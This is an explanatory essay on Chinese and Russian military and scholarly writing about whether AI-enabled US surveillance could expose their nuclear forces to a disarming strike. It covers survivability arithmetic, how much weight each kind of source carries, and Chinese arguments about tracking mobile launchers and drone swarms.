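# Chinese and Russian strategic writing on AI as a threat to their nuclear deterrents

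## Why does a nuclear deterrent depend on not being found?

In a loose body of articles, books and reports, Chinese and Russian military officers, scholars and think-tank analysts ask whether the United States could use artificial intelligence (AI) to locate and destroy their countries' nuclear forces before anyone could fire them. This writing continues an older discussion of US surveillance, accurate conventional missiles and missile defence, and it rests on assumptions about how nuclear weapons deter, most of them from the Cold War.

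A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering one. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. Deterrence therefore depends on what would remain after an attack, and a country with hundreds of warheads can still deter badly if an enemy can hit all of them in the first hour. Survivability is the ability of nuclear forces to come through an enemy's first strike and still be usable. The nuclear command system (the sensors, communications and people through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces) also has to survive, because a launcher that has lost contact with its commanders is of little use.

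A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. A counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate is a disarming strike, the usual Russian term for the US attack that Russian writers fear. A disarming strike need not be nuclear, because precision strikes, which use accurate and usually non-nuclear long-range weapons, might destroy some of the same targets. It also need not destroy every missile if the attacker has missile defences to stop the few that the victim still fires.

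Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first, chiefly because both could retaliate. A government that doubts its forces would survive a first strike has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier. A new way of finding missiles can therefore undermine stability before it works, as long as the other side expects it to work.

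### Hardness, movement and concealment

Missile silos are underground concrete tubes with heavy lids, and their positions are known. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial satellite pictures to describe three new Chinese silo fields, where the silos are about three kilometres apart. It comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US research organisation that publishes the most widely used public estimates of nuclear forces. Silos survive because they are hardened, so an attacker has to land a weapon very close to each one. Distance also protects these fields, which lie beyond the reach of US conventional cruise missiles.

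Even a silo can hide whether it holds a missile. The Pentagon reports that China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, but it may have happened out of view. An attacker who cannot tell full silos from empty ones has to aim at all of them. The United States gets a little of the same benefit because it keeps 450 usable silos for 400 missiles, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

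A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. It is soft, and a near miss will wreck it, so everything turns on whether the attacker knows where it is at the moment the weapon lands. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and the last sighting of it is half an hour old. It may now be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of some 1,250 square kilometres. (Roads narrow the search. Tunnels, forests and decoys widen it again.)

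Kristensen and colleagues judge that no attacker, however large its arsenal, could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because the launchers can shelter in tunnels scattered across vast mountain areas. They offer no calculation to support this. They also expect any nuclear attack to follow a period of rising tension, which would give Chinese crews time to fit warheads to missiles. The force would be in a much worse position if an attack caught it still in its garages.

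Missile submarines are nuclear-powered boats that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, and they rely almost entirely on concealment. Seawater blocks light and radar, so a hunter mostly has to listen, and a boat survives by staying quiet and being at sea. The United States usually has eight to ten of its 14 boats at sea. China has six boats, and satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six in port or at the shipyard. One estimate rates the earliest of China's current class about a hundred times as loud as the quietest US and Russian boats. The FAS researchers think China would probably keep its boats in protected waters near its coast during a war.

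Bombers on the ground have none of these protections. The FAS researchers believe that Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers in June 2025. US crews practise scattering to many small airfields so that an attacker would have to hit more places.

### The forces in 2026

Governments keep most of these numbers secret, so the FAS researchers estimate them from official statements, satellite images and private talks with officials. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a web page that now carries figures for 2026, gives warhead totals for all three countries. Two of the group's tables, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), list launchers by type, so readers can total silos and mobile launchers separately. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm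 International Peace Research Institute, lists the US launchers.

| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 620 | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| Deployed warheads | about 34 | about 1,796 | about 1,770 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 343, not all loaded | 126 | 450, of which 400 loaded |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 132 | 198 | none |
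| Missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 6 (72) | 13 (208) | 14 (280) |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 20 | 60 | 65 |

China also has about 300 launchers for a missile with a range of roughly 4,000 kilometres, too short to reach the US mainland from China. The FAS researchers assume that about a third of these launchers have a nuclear role.

China has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than Russia or the United States, but Kristensen and colleagues think only a little over 300 may have missiles assigned to them. Nearly all Chinese warheads are stored away from the missiles. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on what US officials have said in private, and the researchers attach considerable uncertainty to it. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia's silo and submarine missiles carry their warheads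 all the time and can launch within minutes.

China also pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as no first use. A state that means this can use only the weapons that survive an enemy's first strike. China's arsenal has grown since 2020, when the Pentagon estimated it in the low 200s of warheads, so Chinese authors writing before then had in mind a force about a third of today's size.

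Russia's large warhead total also overstates how well its arsenal would survive an attack, because destroying one launcher can destroy several warheads. The roughly 892 warheads deployed on Russia's land-based missiles are spread over only 324 launchers. Sinking one of its newer submarines would destroy 16 missiles, each carrying several warheads.

### The arithmetic of survival

If an attacker destroys each of 50 launchers with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, an average of 5 survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the probability of destroying each launcher rises to 0.99, the average falls to half a launcher, and the chance that none survives rises to about 60%. In general, if each of *n* launchers is independently destroyed with probability *p*, an average of *n*(1 − *p*) survive, and the chance of losing all of them is *p*ⁿ.

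Raising the attacker's success rate from 90% to 99% thus turns a deterrent that almost certainly works into one that more likely than not fails. That increase is hard to achieve because the attacker has to find a mobile launcher, track it until the weapon arrives, and then hit it. If the three steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 96.5% of the time for an overall rate of 90%, and about 99.7% of the time for an overall rate of 99%.

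Size matters for the same reason. Against 500 launchers, the better attacker, who succeeds 99 times in 100, again leaves 5 survivors on average, and the chance of destroying every launcher falls back to about 0.7%. That chance would be about 27% against the 132 mobile launchers in the Chinese estimate and about 14% against Russia's 198. (Both countries also have silos and submarines, so these are not estimates of the chance of disarming either of them.) Missile defence particularly hurts a small force. If the earlier 50 launchers each carry one single-warhead missile, the attacker's success rate is 0.9, and defences stop half of the missiles launched, the chance that nothing arrives rises from 0.5% to about 8%.

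The same odds also put the attacker at risk. A 60% chance of destroying every launcher is also a 40% chance that at least one survives, and the FAS table lists the typical warhead on a Chinese mobile missile at 425 kilotons, nearly thirty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Few leaders would take that gamble in peacetime. This is less reassuring for the defender, because it has to plan for a crisis in which the attacker already expects a war and compares the gamble with that war rather than with peace.

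The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Launchers of one type hide in the same way, so a sensor or a piece of software that defeats the method for one may defeat it for all. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the attacker has made such an advance and destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and a four-in-five chance that it has not and destroys each with probability of about 0.88. The average probability of destroying any one launcher is still about 0.9, and about 5 of the 50 still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.5% to about 12%. A defender that looked only at averages would miss this increase. It also cannot easily find out which case it is in, because an attacker with such an advance would keep it secret.

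A shared fault can also ruin an attack, since a bug in the tracking software or one successful deception might save every launcher at once. Defenders mix silos, mobile launchers and submarines partly to guard against a shared failure on their own side, because a better way of spotting mobile launchers doesn't help an attacker find submarines.

### What AI is supposed to change

AI could raise the attacker's success rate at each step. Strategists mostly have in mind machine learning, software that picks up patterns from large numbers of examples. Satellites, drones and underwater microphones collect far more data than human analysts can look at, and software could pick out the small part worth their attention. It could tell a missile launcher from a lorry or a decoy. It could also predict a launcher's movements from its past habits and from the roads and bridges able to bear its weight, which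 would shrink those 1,250 square kilometres. In an attack, it could shorten the time between a sighting and an order to fire, and guide a missile in its last seconds of flight by matching what the missile's own sensor detects to the target. Because similar methods apply to radar images and underwater sound, progress in one might carry over to the other, and a mix of forces would then offer less protection.

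AI inside a state's own nuclear command system is a separate subject, although the two are often discussed together. Kristensen and Korda report that AI is generally assumed to do mainly supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it is assumed not to be used for launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. Secrecy makes these assumptions hard to check.

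### Preventive and pre-emptive action

A state that fears for its deterrent might consider acting first, either pre-emptively or preventively. People often confuse the two. Pre-emptive action is an attack on an enemy believed to be about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Preventive action is an attack or sabotage meant to stop a future danger. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb and was not about to have one.

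China or Russia would be acting preventively if it sabotaged American computing centres so that the United States could never build a system for tracking mobile launchers. It would be acting pre-emptively if it fired at US satellites because its leaders believed a disarming strike was hours away. Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after an attack is detected but before it lands. It is neither preventive nor pre-emptive, because the enemy has already fired.

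A state that fears losing its forces is under pressure to use them before they are destroyed, which leads fairly directly to pre-emption. The case for preventive action also assumes that the future system would work, that sabotage or attack now would stop it rather than just delay it, and that retaliation would do less harm than waiting. An author who wants missiles on higher alert, or a faster order to fire, has accepted none of these assumptions.

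## Who writes about this in China and Russia, and how much weight do the texts carry?

Neither government publishes its nuclear war plans or its private assessments of US technology, so outsiders have to rely on published Chinese and Russian texts. Their writers range from presidents to lecturers with no access to secrets. A document about threats to the deterrent carries more weight when a president signs it, because his signature commits his officials to a position. A university journal article that makes the same claim may reflect only what its author had been reading.

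### China: from white papers to university papers

In China, leaders' statements and government white papers carry the most authority but are also the vaguest texts. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) traces how several of them treat human control of weapons. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later a Chinese white paper on arms control returned to an older formula that puts "relevant weapons systems" under human control, without singling out nuclear ones. It is unclear from the text whether the drafters were retreating from what Xi had agreed or just reusing wording from 2021.

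In *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, Mattis (2015) advises would-be analysts of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) to read the defence white papers for terms, concepts and policies, and to look elsewhere for capabilities. He regards the papers as propaganda, but propaganda must contain some truth to be useful.

The books of the PLA's two leading academic institutions, the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University, rank next in authority. Each institution has published its own *Science of Military Strategy*. Mattis ranks the academy's version well above *Unrestricted Warfare*, which two colonels wrote as individuals. Thirty-five researchers wrote the academy's book and coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments, and the academy reports to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military decision-making body. A book produced this way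 can show what the PLA has settled on, but it rarely gives operational detail. Saalman, for example, found few specifics about the nuclear command system in the university's 2020 edition. New editions also appear years apart, which is a real drawback for a fast-moving subject like AI.

*PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, prints commentary by officers and military scholars. Its editors answer to the military leadership, so a commentary shows at least which opinions the leadership will tolerate, but a signed article does not commit anyone senior to its author. Readers can easily give a single article too much weight. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, report what seems to be a general consensus among scholars and some officers that AI should only assist with command at the strategic level and that people should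 make the final decision. They cite only one text for this consensus, a *PLA Daily* article of April 2019 on "autonomous decision-making".

Military and defence-industry journals have less authority but go into far more technical detail. In 2020, for example, *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* published an article by Wu Xiaolong and two colleagues on how AI might affect nuclear weapons. Such an article can show which problems specialists think are worth solving, but not whether anyone senior agrees. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. A sample that large limits the influence of any one eccentric author, although many authors may still share the same mistake.

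University and think-tank scholars have the least authority. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, for instance, wrote a report on AI and international security for a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, a 2019 essay on what open sources can reveal, warns that outsiders struggle to tell well-informed Chinese experts from merely prolific ones. It argues that they are still worth reading because they can shed light on questions the Communist Party has not yet settled.

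### Russia: two communities of experts

Russian authors below the level of government fall into two groups. Officers and military engineers concentrate on military and technical questions, while international-relations scholars treat the same problems as matters of diplomacy and politics. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a European Leadership Network bibliography, draws its material on early warning, command and supporting functions mainly from military journals, and its material on strategic stability and arms control mainly from international-relations journals. The two groups "only occasionally overlap".

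Presidential doctrine outranks the writing of both groups. Vladimir Putin signed a revised policy on nuclear deterrence in November 2024. Such a document can show which dangers the Kremlin officially takes seriously and when it claims it might use nuclear weapons. But Washington is one of the intended readers, and Putin has an interest in appearing more willing to use them than he is.

*Military Thought* (Voennaya Mysl), the main theoretical journal of the Russian Ministry of Defence, is the best source on professional military debate. Officers and military scientists use it to argue over concepts that may or may not become doctrine. A view published there is respectable in the armed forces, but the General Staff has not necessarily adopted it.

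The Russian defence ministry's research institutes are closer to decisions about weapons. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* names Vasily Burenok, head of the ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, as one of the most prominent authors on military AI. His writing can show what the ministry's specialists consider feasible and worth funding, although he also has programmes to promote.

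Civilian institutes and journals have less access to military planning and more contact with foreigners. Karasev (2020), a senior researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), wrote in *Russia in Global Affairs* that many experts want AI and other information technology included in thinking about strategic stability. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Foreign Ministry helped to found, has published an article on military AI that takes official terms from the encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. So some civilians read the military's reference works, but civilian writing is a better guide to what Russian diplomats might propose than to what officers plan.

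The split makes it risky to count opinions. A Moscow scholar who writes that AI will undermine strategic stability may never have discussed it with a missile officer. An officer who writes about faster data processing may leave out strategic stability because it seems a matter for diplomats. The two may also mean different things by "AI". The European Leadership Network bibliography describes a lack of common language that complicates discussion both within and between countries, and proposes a glossary.

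### What the two bibliographies cover

The European Leadership Network, a London-based organisation of past and present European leaders, commissioned both bibliographies, along with a French and a British one. The US State Department's arms-control bureau funded the project.

Su and Yuan, both at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, drew on Chinese-language open-source platforms and databases and on official documents. They sorted the material by topic and illustrated each proposition with at least one quotation, in Chinese and English. They call the review careful but not exhaustive, and concede that they met some of their aims only partly because open material was scarce. They also warn that open writing may exaggerate or misstate China's position because authors see things differently. They give no search terms and don't count how many texts take each side, so the review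 can show that a view exists in Chinese print but not how common it is.

Both bibliographies were compiled to cover AI in nuclear command and decision-making. The use of AI to find launchers and submarines was only marginally within their scope, so a reader who relied on them alone would probably underestimate how much has been written about it.

### Distortions

Censorship shows mainly in what Chinese writers leave out. Su and Yuan observe that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on China's competitors. Writers describe American programmes at length and are much less explicit about China's own. A Chinese engineer who worked out how a satellite could recognise a particular launcher would take a risk by publishing the method. Open writing therefore probably understates specific weaknesses, and a lack of articles about a weakness is not evidence that Beijing has missed it.

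Financial interests encourage both alarm and enthusiasm about AI. The Asan Forum's essay describes Chinese services competing for funds by stressing missions that need expensive equipment, such as long-range naval operations. The same motive would lead a missile officer to stress threats to missiles. Su and Yuan also quote a 2018 newspaper report on the merits of AI for missile guidance. The report may be right, but it is based on an interview with the head of an AI research office at a state missile manufacturer, which has a financial interest in promoting the technology.

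Some texts are written for foreigners. Chinese officials at international forums often portray the United States as the provocateur and China as a benevolent partner, and *Deciphering China’s Intentions* attributes this partly to a wish to divide Washington from its allies. Official translations also need to be read with care. The English version of the November 2025 white paper introduced a new phrase, "human primacy". In 2015 the official translators used "smart" for a Chinese term that has since become the PLA's label for modernisation through AI. Western authors now usually translate that term as "intelligentised".

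Borrowing from the West probably does the most to inflate the evidence. Saalman notes that Western writings inform Chinese academic analyses of AI and nuclear forces, and that Chinese authors include overviews of Western reports on how AI could improve detection, tracking and strikes. Wen Lihao and Long Kun, whom Su and Yuan describe as PLA analysts, follow a 2019 article by James Johnson, a Western scholar, when they list what AI could do in the nuclear field. An American who cites them as evidence of PLA thinking is partly citing Johnson. This doesn't make the fear insincere, since people borrow arguments they find convincing, but ten Chinese articles that draw on the same American report are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. (Authors repeat each other at home too. Two articles on fire-control systems that Su and Yuan quote, from 2015 and 2018 and by different authors, explain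 the purpose of AI in almost the same words.)

Selective translation can make a balanced text seem alarmist or hopeful to readers who don't know Chinese. Su and Yuan quote the Tsinghua report by Chen and Zhu as an example of pessimism, for its argument that AI need only weaken the credibility of retaliation to cause trouble. Saalman reports that argument too, but she also cites Chen and Zhu as optimists who think that better reconnaissance could reassure mistrustful governments and that the technical problems can be solved. Su and Yuan also quote a passage from a 2022 article by Zhang Dongdong on how machine learning could threaten second-strike forces, while Saalman mainly describes the article's discussion of how AI might reduce nuclear risk.

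Foreign access to Chinese sources is shrinking too. The Asan Forum's essay warned in 2019 that foreigners could not count on getting Chinese books and periodicals, or on meeting their authors. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut foreign subscribers off from some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. Erickson's *Studying a Closing China* collects work on how to study the country as Beijing tightens its controls on information. Most of the Chinese articles on AI and nuclear weapons that Su and Yuan quote date from 2018 to 2022. If foreign analysts find fewer articles from after 2022, the drop could reflect either less interest among Chinese authors or reduced access to their work.

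### Cheap talk

A sceptic can fairly call most open writing on nuclear vulnerability "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for a message that the sender gives up nothing by sending and isn't bound by. If Beijing wanted Washington to limit its missile defences, or wanted to justify building more warheads, it would have a reason to encourage articles expressing anxiety about its deterrent, whether or not its missile officers were anxious. Moscow has similar reasons.

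Defenders of this literature reply that working-level journals are a poor channel for propaganda. Few foreigners read *Ship Electronic Engineering*, one of Su and Yuan's sources, and its contributors write for colleagues who would notice nonsense. Such journals also print admissions that a propagandist would leave out. In 2022 Zhao Wei and two co-authors wrote that learning from small samples was too immature to support AI in command, and that existing models were not reliable enough for practical needs. Wang and colleagues likewise found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise major obstacles to using AI and new vulnerabilities it might create.

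The reply is mostly right about foreign audiences, although some of these authors surely know that RAND reads them. It is a much weaker answer to the other distortions. Admitting that Chinese AI falls short is also a way to ask for resources, and Zhao and colleagues go on to recommend drawing on civilian resources and online war games for training data. An author can also repeat a mistaken Western estimate in good faith.

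Disagreement among the writers is better evidence that they mean what they say. Su and Yuan found Chinese experts divided over how much, if at all, AI threatens nuclear deterrence. A government trying to alarm Washington would hardly give so much space to authors who see little to worry about.

Analysts can also check words against behaviour. The Asan Forum's essay gives the example of Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarise the Spratly Islands, which satellite images soon disproved. This check works less well for fears about AI. China's new silo fields fit a fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike, but they fit a fear of accurate missiles without AI equally well, and could also reflect a desire for great-power status. Spending on decoys designed to fool image-recognition software would be stronger evidence, but neither government is likely to publish those figures.

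## How do Chinese writers think AI could expose their land-based missiles?

Chinese strategists worried about their land-based missiles before AI came into the discussion. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), a study of Chinese views of nuclear strategy, found concern that US missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and better surveillance could together weaken China's ability to retaliate. Cunningham and Fravel still expected China to keep a strategy of retaliation rather than plan to use nuclear weapons first.

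Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in 2018 that advances in precision guidance and information networks since the Cold War had made it possible to threaten nuclear forces with long-range conventional strikes. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 review of Chinese writing, cites him and a 2019 article on the growing US ability to detect, track and attack missiles. In that article, an analyst wrote that this ability weakened mutual vulnerability, in which each side knows that the other could destroy it.

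China's no-first-use pledge makes a conventional attack on its nuclear launchers hard to answer. If US conventional missiles destroyed some of them, nobody would yet have used a nuclear weapon, so the pledge would appear to forbid a nuclear reply. Chinese leaders would have to break the pledge or accept a smaller nuclear force.

The force was not especially secure to begin with. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms-control scholar, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and concluded in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike had been, and remained, far from assured. He was writing about a much smaller force than today's. In his view, China sets itself a very low standard for effective deterrence. If an attacker holds back only because it can't be sure of destroying every weapon, a modest improvement in its tracking matters far more than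 it would if many weapons were likely to survive.

### Why a little doubt may be enough

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng had already based an argument about AI on this kind of sensitivity in a 2019 report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). *Uncertainties* (2020), CISS's English notice of the report, describes AI as still "weak", meaning that a system can do only a particular task. Weak AI is enough for their argument, since telling a missile launcher from a lorry is one such task.

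In Su and Yuan's translation, Chen and Zhu treat the credibility of retaliation as the basis of nuclear relations between great powers. They argue that AI can weaken that credibility even if it doesn't give anyone a reliable way to destroy a whole nuclear force.

Chen and Zhu expect one of two reactions. Leaders who face a nuclear threat have extremely little time to decide, so they come under greater pressure to strike first. Alternatively, a government may develop more dangerous weapons to make up for a weaker deterrent. The resulting arms race then forces countries to field unsafe AI systems, which makes the situation even less stable.

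A small loss of credibility would probably not lead to war by itself. But Chinese planners can't know how American leaders would judge the odds in a crisis. The planners also have a reason to build more missiles long before the odds become alarming. Chen and Zhu's argument therefore explains an arms build-up better than it explains a first strike.

The US Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the same route to an arms race, in which a country may build a larger nuclear force to offset better tracking of its mobile missiles. The paper also reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in such tracking. So the Chinese military has reasons to learn how it works besides fear for its own missiles.

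A year before Chen and Zhu, an American paper, RAND (2018), similarly argued that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. Finding and targeting every enemy launcher is extremely difficult, but the advantage would be so large that states might pursue it anyway, even at the risk of alarming their rivals. A Chinese planner who accepts this would have reason to worry that Washington is trying to build a tracking system and might come to trust it, even without believing that the system works.

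Zhang Dongdong (2022), whose article Su and Yuan also translate, thinks a state might want the ability to carry out a disarming strike for bargaining power, even if it doesn't intend to use it. He expects AI to make it much easier to disarm a nuclear state with conventional weapons, even for attackers that have no nuclear weapons. He thinks states would then stop accepting mutual vulnerability and start exploiting each other's weaknesses.

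In *Intelligent Autonomous Weapon*, Huang Zhong (2020) expects the state that leads in AI to become more willing to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons to gain an overall advantage. He expects a state that is losing an AI-driven conventional war to be tempted to use tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. This danger could arise even if every Chinese missile launcher stayed hidden. Huang was a lecturer at a university of foreign studies in Guangdong, so his article is a weak guide to what the Rocket Force fears.

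### From a picture to a target

Chinese writers on technical subjects describe the search for missiles as a series of tasks that software could do faster than people. Wu Xiaolong and his colleagues, in their 2020 article on AI and nuclear weapons, write that AI could compare intelligence from many sources and predict where an enemy may deploy nuclear weapons. Han Hongtao (2022), in the journal *National Defence Technology*, writes that AI could also predict an opponent's production, testing and possible use of these weapons. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing (2021) argue that a technologically advanced country could use AI to detect, identify, track and destroy mobile and concealed launch platforms, and might hope to eliminate an opponent's nuclear force in a single strike.

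The fullest recent account is *The Impact of US Military AI on China–US Strategic Stability* (2025), by two Shanghai scholars, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao. It appeared in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank. Ding and Jiang suggest that US software could automatically recognise and classify nuclear facilities and missile silos, and pick out unusual activity in masses of data. Analysts could then use the results to predict where launchers will go, track them and target them.

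Ding and Jiang support their argument with an example in which stealth drones drop sensors and a computer system combines the data into constantly updated pictures of mobile-missile positions and patrol patterns. They cite a 2015 article by two Western scholars, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green. It was published two years before the Pentagon set up Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone video with AI, which Ding and Jiang treat as the moment when the US military's adoption of AI sped up. Their evidence of secret American projects to use AI against nuclear missiles is a 2018 Reuters report. They may be right about where the technology is heading, but their article isn't independent Chinese confirmation that the United States can track mobile missiles this way.

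Ding and Jiang also mention that researchers at the University of Missouri demonstrated software trained to find suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images. These prepared sites don't move, so an analyst can check the software's results a week later. Results for mobile launchers are harder to check because the launchers may move within hours.

They then consider the tracking threat alongside improvements in US attack and defence. AI could improve American aircraft and missiles, weaken China's second-strike forces by making launch bases and submarines easier to find, and help US missile defences identify and track incoming warheads. If all three happened together, the balance between attack and defence would shift in Washington's favour, giving the United States a stronger motive to strike first. They hedge these claims throughout with "may" and "could".

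Some of their examples are weak. They count the MQ-25A, a drone that refuels other aircraft in flight, as a nuclear danger because it has refuelled an F/A-18F fighter, which they describe as possibly nuclear-armed. But US aircraft carriers stopped carrying nuclear bombs in the early 1990s. They also cite new fuses that time the explosion of US warheads more precisely. These could matter a great deal against silos, but they do not require AI, so the example belongs to the older worry about accuracy.

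Some American researchers also worry about the tracking threat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says US military leaders should think hard before building systems such as one that would autonomously track Chinese mobile launchers, because it could contribute to an arms race.

Chinese scholars were still discussing the general problem in 2026. CISS's *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), which introduces a discussion held that July, observes that military operations are becoming markedly more transparent and asks whether AI will strengthen stability or make miscalculation more likely. Jiang's *What is nuclear order?* (August 2026) argues that the Cold War system of US and Soviet rules has gone for good and that nothing has yet replaced it. Yuan (2026), Su's co-author, cites a 2024 article by Guo Cuiping and Liu Meijun on how military AI reshapes the balance between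 attack and defence, a balance that Ding and Jiang fear is tipping.

### Following one launcher

Ding and Jiang don't estimate how long a Chinese launcher stays out of sight, although the danger depends on it. If a launcher can drive at speed *v* and nobody has seen it for a time *t*, it may be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². An attacker who halves the time between sightings therefore cuts the area to a quarter.

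The table below is based on three assumptions, all round numbers for illustration: a launcher moves at 50 kilometres an hour, a nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within three kilometres, and a conventional warhead wrecks any launcher within 50 metres. The last two columns divide one area by another. A real attacker would need more weapons, because the areas they destroy would overlap.

| Time unseen | Furthest distance | Area to search | Nuclear warheads to cover it | Conventional warheads to cover it |
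|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 km | about 1,960 sq km | about 70 | 250,000 |
| 20 minutes | 17 km | about 870 sq km | about 31 | about 111,000 |
| 5 minutes | 4 km | about 55 sq km | 2 | about 7,000 |
| 20 seconds | 0.3 km | about 0.24 sq km | 1 | about 31 |

A nuclear attack on the launchers is wildly impractical if 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and impact, but feasible if only five do. Five minutes is still far too long for conventional weapons, so the conventional disarming strike that Chinese writers fear would require either tracking each launcher until impact or using missiles that can find the launchers themselves as they arrive.

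Ding and Jiang cite a report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, working closely with the US military, used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That looks like a very large gain in the table, but the launcher also keeps moving while the missile flies. If the flight takes 30 minutes, even a 20-second decision leaves the attacker in the top row of the table, unless someone sends the missile new positions on the way.

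Roads reduce the area an attacker has to search. If roads in hilly country make every journey 1.4 times as long as the straight line, a launcher that has driven 25 kilometres is at most 18 kilometres away, which roughly halves the search area. On a single road without junctions, the attacker would have to search only 50 kilometres of road, 25 in each direction. Crews can make their habits harder to predict by varying their routes, but they have little control over which bridges can bear a launcher's weight.

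Tunnels help the defender. An attacker who watches a launcher drive into a mountain knows roughly where it is but may have no weapon that can reach it, and must then watch every exit. If the tunnel has four exits and the watch on one of them lapses, the launcher might be inside or 25 kilometres down the road. But tunnel entrances don't move, so accurate conventional weapons might block them and trap the launcher for hours or days. It would survive but couldn't be used to retaliate until someone dug it out.

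Cameras can't see the ground through cloud, and ordinary cameras can't see it in the dark. Radar works in both conditions, but its images are harder to interpret. A satellite in low orbit is also overhead for only a few minutes at a time. If bad weather prevents every second look, the time between looks doubles and the search area grows fourfold.

More frequent observation alone won't stop software from mistaking decoys and ordinary traffic for launchers. Suppose software examines 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries, recognises 99% of the launchers, and mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers. It would raise 1,099 alarms, of which only 99 would be correct. An analyst could dismiss many of the false alarms by checking the location, for example if the lorry is outside a supermarket. Decoys are harder to dismiss because they appear where real launchers would, with the escorts a real launcher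 would have.

One Chinese passage that Su and Yuan translate predicts that states will hide or redesign their launchers to fool an opponent's software, and contaminate its training data so that it misclassifies objects. The passage adds that users of such systems often struggle to check the results in the real world. Su and Yuan's footnote cites a 2021 article on AI in national defence, but the page number fits the article by Chen Xi and colleagues better. If the passage does come from Chen's article, some Chinese writers who fear AI tracking also know fairly well how to disrupt it.

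An attacker also has to find the launcher repeatedly. If it looks every half hour and has a 95% chance of identifying the right vehicle each time, its chance of following the launcher for a whole day without a break is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%. At 99% per look the chance is about 62%, and at 99.9% it is about 95%. Slightly more accurate software could therefore make a full day of unbroken tracking much more likely. The attacker can sometimes find a launcher it has lost, and it needs to know the launchers' positions only when it chooses to strike, though it needs all of them at that moment.

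### Drones that search and strike

Chinese writers worry about drones as weapons as well as sensors, because a drone already circling above a launcher has almost no distance to fly to attack it. Han warns that AI-enabled unmanned systems could attack hidden nuclear launch platforms and their supporting facilities as they discover them.

In July 2021 a commentator in *PLA Daily* wrote that swarms of drones could get through several layers of air defence and pre-emptively strike the forces China would need for a nuclear counterattack. China Brief lists the possible targets as the missiles' launch platforms, the nuclear command system and the early-warning sensors. Swarms suit this task because an attack can succeed even if most of the drones are shot down. Even a small explosive charge could disable a mobile launcher.

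The *PLA Daily* commentator called the result "unilateral assured destruction", a play on the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction". Zhang Dongdong used the same Chinese phrase in his article the following year, so it was evidently circulating, and the two texts may not be independent.

China Brief also cites a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun on the militarisation of AI and its effects on security. A year earlier, they had proposed that states agree not to attack nuclear facilities with autonomous weapons. They presumably think such attacks could happen, though they might also want the agreement for diplomatic reasons.

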